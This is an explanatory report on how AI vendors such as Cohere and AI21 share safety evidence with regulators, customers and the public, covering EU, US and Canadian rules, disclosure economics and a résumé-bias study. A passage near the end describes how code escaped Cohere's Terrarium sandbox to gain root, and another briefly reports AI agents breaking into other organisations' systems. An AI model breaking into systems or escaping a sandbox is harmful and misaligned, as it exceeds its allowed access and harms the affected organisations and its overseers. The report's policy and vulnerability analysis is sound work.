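The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which turns the legal requirements into a list of items to fill in. The form marks which of three groups each item is for: the AI Office, national authorities or businesses building on the model. Signatories must offer businesses their items unprompted. The AI Office gets its items only on request and must state a legal basis and a purpose. National authorities must request theirs through the AI Office.

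A business can also ask a signatory for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the signatory normally has 14 days to provide it. An insurer could use this to ask about bias. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they put in the form, but doesn't require it.

The safety and security chapter is much more demanding, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. Cohere's signature therefore doesn't commit it to giving the Commission safety results for other models.

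AI21 can legally decline to sign the code, but it must then comply with the Act in some other way and show the Commission that its way is adequate. Signing mostly makes compliance simpler for a developer, because the Commission then focuses on whether it follows the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. There is no deadline, so AI21 could still sign, but with about 70 employees left and no standalone models to sell, it may not think the work worthwhile.

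### Powers and fines

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to fix a problem and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

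The €15 million limit would apply to a company of Cohere's size. Cohere's 2025 revenue was $240 million, according to Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026), and 3% of that is about $7 million. The maximum fine would be roughly 7% of Cohere's revenue.

The power to test models could matter more than the power to demand documents. If a vendor has never measured how its model describes people with foreign names, it has no document to hand over, but the Commission could measure this itself.

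Businesses can also start the process. The AI Office has opened separate complaint channels for companies that build on general-purpose models, the public, and whistleblowers. An insurer whose vendor refuses to provide the required documents could complain, although it would be reporting a supplier it depends on.

### State laws in the US

California and New York regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, which their laws call frontier models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

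The California and New York laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York lawmakers replaced their original test for large developers with California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

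| Document | Who must produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The state |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from a developer's own use of its models (California) | Large frontier developers | The state |

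Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and normally 15 days in California. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. Confidentiality makes sense because a detailed report could teach others how to repeat an attack, and developers may write more frankly if only the state will read it. But other states can't routinely see the reports either. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

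Cohere's and AI21's models almost certainly fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model the size of Cohere's Command A would need about 150 trillion tokens of training data to reach it. AI21 hasn't disclosed how much computing it used to train Jamba, but reaching the threshold would have taken over 160 times as much as the older Jurassic-2 used.

Cohere's 2025 revenue was also less than half of the $500 million threshold. The company could pass the threshold in a few years, especially after the merger with Aleph Alpha, but it would also have to train a much bigger model to come under either law.

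Even if the laws covered these vendors, they wouldn't help the insurer much. New York defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A critical safety incident can be smaller, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a model that describes some claimants as evasive wouldn't count.

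#### Informing business customers

Neither state's frontier law requires a developer to tell its business customers about a problem directly. Colorado came closest with a 2024 AI law. As passed, the law required developers of AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and insurance, to give customers a description of the system's known limitations and how they had tested it for discrimination. Developers also had to warn customers and the state's attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had caused, or probably caused, discrimination.

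Cohere's and AI21's standard contracts lack this kind of warning. But Colorado's lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after companies objected, so a customer should check the current text before relying on any of these duties.

### Financial supervisors

Supervisors of banks and insurers can ask how those firms manage their suppliers. If a bank has a vendor's audit report or test results on file, its supervisor can usually read them, regardless of the bank's NDA with the vendor. Supervisors can therefore see documents from vendors they don't regulate.

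In the EU, the main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts and make it available to supervisors. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the customer and its supervisor inspect the vendor and take copies of relevant documents. Cohere's and AI21's standard terms have no such clause, so an EU bank would need to add one before relying on their hosted models for such a function.

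DORA is mostly about whether technology keeps working and stays secure. A supervisor using it is more likely to ask about outages and security breaches than about biased summaries. It also works best when the bank has a continuing contract with a vendor. If a bank downloads Command A+ and runs it without Cohere's help, there may be no vendor to inspect.

EU authorities also supervise some technology companies directly, if enough of the financial system depends on them. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses but not Cohere or AI21.

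Canada's approach is closer to model safety. Guideline E-23, from the federal banking and insurance supervisor OSFI, is about the risk that a model gives wrong or harmful results. It covers AI models, including those an institution buys from vendors. OSFI expects institutions to list their models, rate the risk of each, have them independently reviewed, and monitor them in use. A bank must still do this when a vendor keeps its methods secret.

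E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. It could matter a lot to Cohere, which has worked with the Royal Bank of Canada on a version of its North software for banks. A Canadian bank that must explain to OSFI how it checked a model for bias has a strong reason to ask the vendor for test results or to run its own tests. The guideline doesn't require vendors to answer, but a vendor that refuses may lose the sale.

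The EU AI Act will add a similar route for some uses. Its rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people can repay a loan, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The company responsible for such a system will have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and have written agreements with its suppliers about the information they provide. A bank's loan assistant could fall under these rules, but an insurer's claims tool probably wouldn't, because the list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, not claims handling.

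### Government buyers

A government can also get documents the way any other large customer can, by refusing to buy without them. Cohere received a FedRAMP High authorisation in May 2026. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the security of cloud services, and High is its level for the most sensitive unclassified data, such as law enforcement and health records.

To get this authorisation, a vendor must describe its security controls in detail and have them assessed. It must also keep a list of unfixed weaknesses and update the government on its progress in fixing them. Federal agencies can read these documents, while the public sees little more than the service's name and level of approval. An agency therefore learns more than a typical company does from a SOC 2 report, but what it learns is still about information security.

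Federal buyers have separate rules on behaviour. In December 2025, the White House's budget office told agencies what to collect when they buy language models:

- the vendor's usage policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad output.

Agencies can ask for more if they need it, including test results. The rules carry out a July 2025 executive order that calls for AI output to be truthful and politically neutral, so agencies may pay more attention to political bias than to whether a model treats claimants equally.

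The first three items are often already public, so a vendor could meet the basic requirement without revealing anything new. For example, an agency that accepted Cohere's card for Command A+ as it stands would get no safety results.

### Have regulators asked for anything?

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

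The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, didn't name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

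Cohere could be among the 30, since its summaries appear to be missing, and so could AI21. But the Commission wouldn't learn from a copyright request how either company's models behave. Virkkunen also said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close talks with them for months. Those talks are private too, so a developer that received no request may still have given the Commission information.

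OpenAI and Anthropic are the only confirmed recipients of the EU AI Office's information requests. The office questioned both companies after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Both companies publish long system cards, so even the most detailed public documents don't necessarily contain the information a regulator needs.

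There is less evidence about the other routes. Cohere's FedRAMP authorisation shows that US officials have had access to the company's security documents. Bank examinations are confidential, so a supervisor may have read a Cohere or AI21 report in a bank's files without anyone outside knowing.

Cohere would also have trouble answering the Commission's question about monitoring, since it notes in its training summary that it usually can't see what customers type into its models. A regulator who wanted to know how people use Command A+ would have to ask Cohere's customers.

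## Can private disclosure protect people who are not customers?

Private disclosure can protect people who aren't customers, but only through customers who have a reason to look after them and know what to ask. It works best when the same failure harms both customers and outsiders, such as when a model invents facts in a loan file. It works badly for people like job applicants, who may never learn that a model described them unfairly.

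### The case for private disclosure

Supporters of sharing safety evidence only with customers can make four arguments. Customers bear losses when a model fails, so they demand evidence. They can judge that evidence, and they know how they will use the model. Publishing some of the details would also help attackers.

#### Customers pay for failures

A bank loses money when its AI assistant gets loan summaries wrong, and it may switch vendors. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that even without product liability, market forces often push firms to make products safer because their sales may fall if they don't.

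Market pressure on a firm to prevent harm is weaker when someone other than the buyer suffers it. Buyers who expect losses can pay the firm less, but a job applicant screened with its product pays it nothing. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) reports that even Polinsky and Shavell argue that the law should make firms pay for harm to third parties.

A defender of private disclosure could reply that the law already gives customers a reason to care about third parties. Cohere notes in its safety framework that its customers may have legal duties not to discriminate. If an employer had to compensate every applicant it wronged, it would want evidence about bias.

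But applicants have to find out they were wronged before they can seek compensation. If each wronged applicant loses $50,000, and one in 100 discovers it and wins full compensation, the employer can expect to pay an average of $500 per wronged applicant, or 1% of the harm.

#### Customers can judge the evidence

A large bank has risk specialists who can ask how a vendor chose its test prompts, but a member of the public might see a score of 70% on deliberately difficult prompts and conclude that the model is dangerous three times in ten.

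However, many customers lack such specialists. In *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) modelled a market in which only some customers understand what a firm discloses. If too few understand it, the firm may disclose nothing, and requiring disclosure by law would then benefit at least some customers. They conclude that such requirements suit information that is relatively hard to understand, which fairly describes safety evaluations.

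Small customers could still benefit from the work of large ones. If a bank makes a vendor fix a biased model and the vendor puts the fix in its standard product, a credit union using that product benefits without reading any safety documentation. Enkrypt AI's safer version of Jamba 1.5 Mini, however, was a separate download. The bank's NDA may also stop it from telling the credit union what to ask the vendor.

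#### Customers know how they will use the model

A general bias score can't tell a hospital how a model will handle its referral letters, and no public document could cover every use.

The people a model describes may also know things that the customer doesn't. An applicant would notice immediately that a summary had left out a professional licence, but the employer might not. The customer's knowledge is a good reason for it to run its own tests, but not for the vendor to keep general results confidential. If a vendor worries that outsiders would misread those results, it could publish a short explanation of what each test covered.

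#### Publication could help attackers

The argument for withholding details is most convincing for the exact prompts that make a model write malware, especially before the vendor has fixed the problem. Withholding test prompts in general can also keep developers from training their models to pass a test without making them safer. For this reason, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) includes only samples of its prompts.

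Failure rates reveal much less to attackers than prompts do. They could help a criminal choose the weakest model, but a vendor could reduce this risk by reporting broad categories or waiting until it had a fix. If a model's weights are open, attackers can look for weaknesses themselves. Attackers are hardly a concern when the failure is a biased résumé summary.

### Why good vendors might publish anyway

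Vendors with good results have a reason to publish them even if nobody forces them to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that this pressures worse vendors to publish too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the argument, which economists call unravelling. The firm with the best news reveals it, so buyers conclude that a silent firm isn't the best. The second-best firm then has a reason to reveal its own results, and so on down the list.

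Suppose a tool that summarises résumés is worth $100,000 a year to an employer, minus the cost of any biased summaries. Five vendors, A to E, know that biased summaries from their tools would cost the employer $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 respectively. The employer knows this range but can't tell which vendor is which, so it offers a vendor that doesn't disclose its cost a price based on the average.

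| Vendors still silent | Average cost of bias | Price for a silent vendor | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $30,000 | $70,000 | A (gets $90,000) and B (gets $80,000) |
| C, D, E | $40,000 | $60,000 | C (gets $70,000) |
| D, E | $45,000 | $55,000 | D (gets $60,000) |
| E | $50,000 | $50,000 | Nobody |

By the end, the employer knows how bad E's tool is, although E never published anything.

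Cohere can show its safety scores for Command A+ to each serious buyer under an NDA, so buyers need not treat the lack of public scores as bad news. Vendor A could do the same and still get its $90,000. The unravelling would then happen in private, and outsiders couldn't tell vendors with good results from those with bad ones.

### When silence isn't read as bad news

The argument also requires buyers to understand the evidence and be suspicious when it is missing. If only one employer in five could understand vendor A's results, and A negotiated each price separately, its average gain from revealing them would fall from $20,000 to $4,000 per sale. If preparing the evidence cost $5,000 per sale, A would have no reason to reveal it.

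Buyers may also be too trusting when a developer withholds information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants could reveal or withhold information and others had to guess what it was. Those with the information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of those guessing weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that chooses one model a year gets little such feedback, particularly about harm to other people.

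#### When other people bear the cost

Now suppose applicants bear nine-tenths of the cost of biased summaries. The employer's own losses range from $1,000 with A's tool to $5,000 with E's, and A gains $2,000 by revealing its results. Even a buyer that understands the evidence perfectly has little reason to pay more for the fairer tool. If the employer bore none of the cost, all five tools would be worth the same to it.

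#### When a vendor may not have tested

A vendor may also be silent because it has no test results to publish. Suppose there are five more vendors that have never tested their tools, and the employer can't tell them from vendors hiding bad results. The employer expects an untested tool to cost it the average of $30,000. After A, B and C publish, it expects a silent vendor's tool to cost it about $34,300, so it pays about $65,700. D would get only $60,000 by publishing, so D and E stay silent.

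*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models firms that decide whether to pay for information about their products' risks. In the model, a duty to publish the results can lead firms to test less, because they can no longer withhold bad results.

In the example, an untested vendor gets $65,700 if disclosure is voluntary. If it tests its tool, and the tool is equally likely to turn out like A, B, C, D or E, the vendor can expect about $74,300 because it can hide a bad result. Testing is therefore worth about $8,600 to the vendor. If it had to publish every test result, buyers would treat silence as a sign that it hadn't tested and pay $70,000. Testing would also bring in $70,000 on average, so the vendor would gain nothing from it.

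In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing keeps some of its value under a duty to publish, but less than under voluntary disclosure. They conclude that either rule could be better for society, because voluntary disclosure produces more favorable information but lets firms withhold the unfavorable information they have. If firms had to pay for all the harm their products caused, the choice of rule wouldn't matter, because buyers would be fully compensated. Cohere's and AI21's contracts fall far short of imposing that liability.

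However, the model includes only harm to the people who buy the product. Extra testing doesn't help a job applicant if the vendor neither publishes the result nor fixes the problem.

#### When audiences want different things

A vendor may also stay silent because it doesn't know who will be reading. Bond et al. show that risk-averse firms may prefer silence when they are unsure what their audience wants. A school might welcome a model that refuses 10% of difficult requests, while a company's security staff might choose a different model. The vendor can explain the refusal rate to each of them privately, but it can't control how readers interpret the rate once it is public.

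### A résumé summariser

Cohere's risk table includes a résumé summariser, run on files in an employer's private cloud, that unfairly costs an applicant a job opportunity.

Two Cohere researchers and two from the University of California, Irvine tested something very similar in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They studied a hiring system that ranks résumés against a job advert and then summarises the best ones. They used 525 résumés written by Cohere's Command-R model and 1,175 from a public collection. To each résumé they added first names typical of Black or white men or women, and in some tests also matching clubs, awards and volunteer work.

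#### Summaries and rankings

Six models summarised the résumés. The researchers used statistical tests to compare the summaries for different groups on readability, tone and similar measures, much as Cohere did in its CV test of Command A. Human resources staff helped confirm that these measures matched people's preferences.

Changing an applicant's gender made almost no difference for any model. Changing race produced significant differences in about 17% of the tests for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Command-R was the only model with no significant differences by race. Command-R had also written the résumés, which might have made them easier for it to summarise consistently. However, the researchers report similar trends for the public résumés.

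The results were worse at the ranking stage. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, which scores how closely a résumé matches a job advert, had the most uneven results of the four ranking models. When the researchers pooled the results by occupation, the top résumés were unevenly spread across the four groups for 45% of occupations on average. White women were the largest group in the top tenth 48% of the time, compared with 4% for Black men.

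The same Cohere model was also the most stable of the four when a name changed. On average across the four models, changing the race or gender suggested by a name pushed a top-five résumé out of the top five 46% of the time. Swapping one name for another from the same group had a similar effect, so the problem may largely be that the rankings are fragile in general. Mistral's model dropped 73% of its top five when only the spacing changed. An applicant can lose an interview this way even if neither the employer nor the model consistently favors any group.

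These results cover 2024 models, English résumés and two racial groups, so they may not apply to Command A+ or Embed 5. But they show that a vendor can help publish a detailed test of a sensitive use. Seshadri and colleagues also made their data and code public.

#### Who knows what

Suppose an employer uses this kind of system to choose 20 of 400 job applicants, and the system unfairly rejects one applicant.

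| Who | What they know | What they probably don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model did on its own test résumés | Whom the employer's system rejected |
| Employer | Every résumé, ranking and summary | What would have happened if the applicant had a different name |
| Applicant | Their own résumé and the rejection | The ranking, the summary, or even that a model was involved |
| Researcher | How available models treat test résumés | Which employers use them, and with what instructions |
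| Regulator | Whatever it finds when it investigates | Which employer to investigate if nobody complains |

The employer is in the best position to discover whether the system discriminates. It could rerun old résumés with only the names changed. But if the test showed discrimination, a rejected applicant's lawyer might later demand the results. A cautious employer may therefore prefer not to test, much like the vendors in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

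If the employer does test, it should check whether differences in wording affect decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) offers one method, in which a model plays a hiring manager and rates the applicant in each summary from 1 to 10 for competence, initiative and fit. Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests whether models pick up on subtler clues in anonymised résumés, such as a language the applicant speaks. The model chooses between a résumé with such a clue and a neutral version with the same qualifications, so a fair model should choose each version half the time. The paper tests 18 models and names eight providers as examples, but neither Cohere nor AI21 is among them.

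The vendor can't see a private deployment, so it depends on the customer to report problems. Cohere points out that a model could harm job applicants simply by refusing to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones. The employer might treat such refusals as a technical fault and never report them to the vendor.

Researchers have trouble learning how employers use language models in hiring. Seshadri and colleagues interviewed several companies that do so, but couldn't share the details because of NDAs. Job applicants therefore can't use that research to find out whether a particular employer uses one.

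### What outsiders can find out for themselves

#### Independent safety tests

Contreras' 2025 study is a rare outside safety test that includes both vendors. His company, Aymara, sells such tests. In May and June 2025, he gave 20 models 250 prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers in ten areas, such as self-harm, fraud and privacy. Another model graded the answers, and Contreras dropped 24 prompts whose answers it had graded inconsistently. A human checked 226 of the remaining answers and agreed with the grading model 93% of the time.

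| Model | Safe answers, averaged across the ten areas |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 (highest) | 86.2% |
| Average of all 20 models | 73.2% |
| AI21's Jamba 1.5 Mini and Jamba 1.5 Large | Between 59.5% and 67.4% |
| Cohere's Command R+ | Between 59.5% and 67.4% |
| Cohere's Command R (lowest) | 52.4% |

The low scores are a warning, but they don't prove that Cohere's and AI21's models are less safe than any particular competitor's. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models. Command R came last overall but gave safe answers to 91% of misinformation prompts.

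Some of the failures, such as reciting song lyrics or pretending to be a celebrity, would also matter little to an employer. The test of hate speech and bias included requests to list national stereotypes, but it didn't check whether a model treats two similar people differently. Contreras counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

The test was partly out of date when he ran it. Cohere had already released Command A, and AI21 had retired Jamba 1.5 Mini from its own service, although Amazon still offered it.

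There is less independent evidence about newer models. The testing company Artificial Analysis tested Command A+ on factual questions in May 2026. Its *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports that the model ranked first for avoiding invented answers, with 86%, but answered only 9% of the questions correctly. These figures and its overall score of −4 suggest that out of 100 questions it got about 9 right and 13 wrong, and mostly declined to answer the other 78. An employer would rather have a model that declines to answer than one that invents a qualification, but this test measured knowledge, not harmful output or summaries.

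#### Testing open weights

Researchers could run a better test themselves by downloading Command A+ or Jamba2 and using Seshadri and colleagues' code and résumés.

People who download the model to test it would still need suitable hardware and would have to guess how employers use it. An employer might tell the model to write in a particular style, add a filter or train it further on past hiring decisions. Any of these changes could reduce or increase its bias. Testing the downloaded model can reveal a weakness, but not how many applicants it has affected.

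#### Bug bounties and research grants

Cohere pays outsiders who find security flaws, but its trust portal links this bug bounty to rules for "security research (i.e. vulnerability discovery)". Someone who found biased summaries might therefore not qualify for a reward or for the protections Cohere offers researchers. AI21 had no bug bounty in 2025.

Academics, non-profits and public bodies can use Cohere's subsidised model access to test for bias, but Cohere doesn't say that grant holders can see its confidential results. In one of its own exercises, Cohere changed the wording of a model's safety instructions to find out when the model would stop following them. Cohere turned the findings into a test for later models, but gives no scores in its safety framework.

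#### The Terrarium vulnerability

Outsiders sometimes learn a lot about a security flaw. For example, the CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains how code could escape from Terrarium, an open-source program from Cohere that runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the rest of a system.

Terrarium provided sandboxed code with a stand-in for a web page that was still connected to JavaScript's basic functions. The code could use this connection to reach the program running the sandbox, then execute any command with full administrator rights inside its container. An attacker could read sensitive files, access databases on the same network and possibly break out of the container.

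The security researcher Jeremy Brown found the flaw with the help of AI. The public records show what happened next:

- **19 February 2026.** The CERT Coordination Center's date for notifying Cohere.
- **14 April.** The flaw's entry appeared in the public list of software vulnerabilities. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) reproduces the entry, which recorded no known attacks.
- **21 April.** The CERT Coordination Center published its explanation.
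- **24 April.** It updated the page to say that Cohere had released a fix, version 1.0.1, and would make no more updates to Terrarium.

BeyondMachines' early report, *Critical Unpatched Sandbox Escape in Cohere AI Terrarium Allows Root Code Execution*, had told users to stop using the program because Cohere wouldn't fix it. The timing suggests publicity encouraged Cohere to release the patch, although Cohere may already have been working on it.

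The records also conflict on version 1.0.1, which the CIRCL copy lists as affected and the CERT Coordination Center lists as the fix. Anyone can see this conflict and ask about it, but a customer who privately received only one of these statements would have no way to notice it.

The Terrarium flaw shows that people who aren't customers can get detailed information about a weakness, including advice on protecting themselves. But Terrarium is a tool for running code, so the flaw isn't evidence of how Cohere's models behave. Researchers have no equally well-established place to record that a model describes some applicants unfairly.

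### Between secrecy and full publication

#### Public summaries of private reports

A vendor could keep its full test report private but publish the subject, date, number of prompts and failure rate for each test. SOC 3 reports already summarize security audits for the public in a similar way. The summary wouldn't need to include prompts that could help an attacker.

The main objection is that the vendor would choose what to include. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart that makes one model look cheaper to own. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer should wonder which comparisons the salesman left out. An AI vendor could similarly publish its test of résumé summaries and leave out a bad result for rankings.

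An independent reviewer could compare the summary with the full report and list any missing tests. This would cost money, and somebody would have to check the reviewer. A duty to publish could also discourage testing, as Polinsky and Shavell warn. A rule could avoid this by requiring particular tests, but vendors might then train their models to do well on those tests and neglect other problems.

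#### Access for vetted researchers

Vendors could instead show their full reports to approved researchers and let them publish general findings. This might reveal more information than a rule requiring full publication. Bond et al. argue that firms disclose less when rules require disclosure to be entirely public. A researcher who read several vendors' reports could also notice a weakness that all those vendors share, which customers bound by separate NDAs would probably miss.

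If vendors decided which researchers could read their private safety documentation, they could choose friendly ones, who might soften their criticism to keep their access. An outside body could choose the researchers instead, and the access agreement could let them publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, without the vendor's approval. Vendors would still worry about leaks, and smaller ones might struggle to spare the staff time.

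#### A public record of harmful behaviour

Researchers could also record harmful model behaviour the way they record software vulnerabilities. An entry might give the model's version, the type and frequency of harm, when the vendor heard about it and what the vendor did. An employer could check the record before buying a résumé-screening tool.

A model's behaviour is harder to record than a security flaw. Two researchers could get different failure rates by wording their prompts differently, and a vendor's competitors could submit trivial complaints. The organisation running the record could require a minimum number of prompts and a published method, and print the vendor's reply. Even then, a model might have many entries because researchers tested it more than other models.

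#### Telling applicants

An employer could tell applicants that a model had ranked or summarised their résumés, and let them read the summaries. The vendor wouldn't have to reveal anything confidential. Applicants could correct factual mistakes, such as a missing licence, before the employer made a decision.

An applicant couldn't tell from a single summary whether the model was biased, because they would have nothing to compare it with. The employer could also publish the results of a test that changed the names on résumés, but might worry about lawsuits. An applicant whose résumé ranked too low for the system to summarise would have no summary to read, even though Seshadri and colleagues found most of the bias at the ranking stage.
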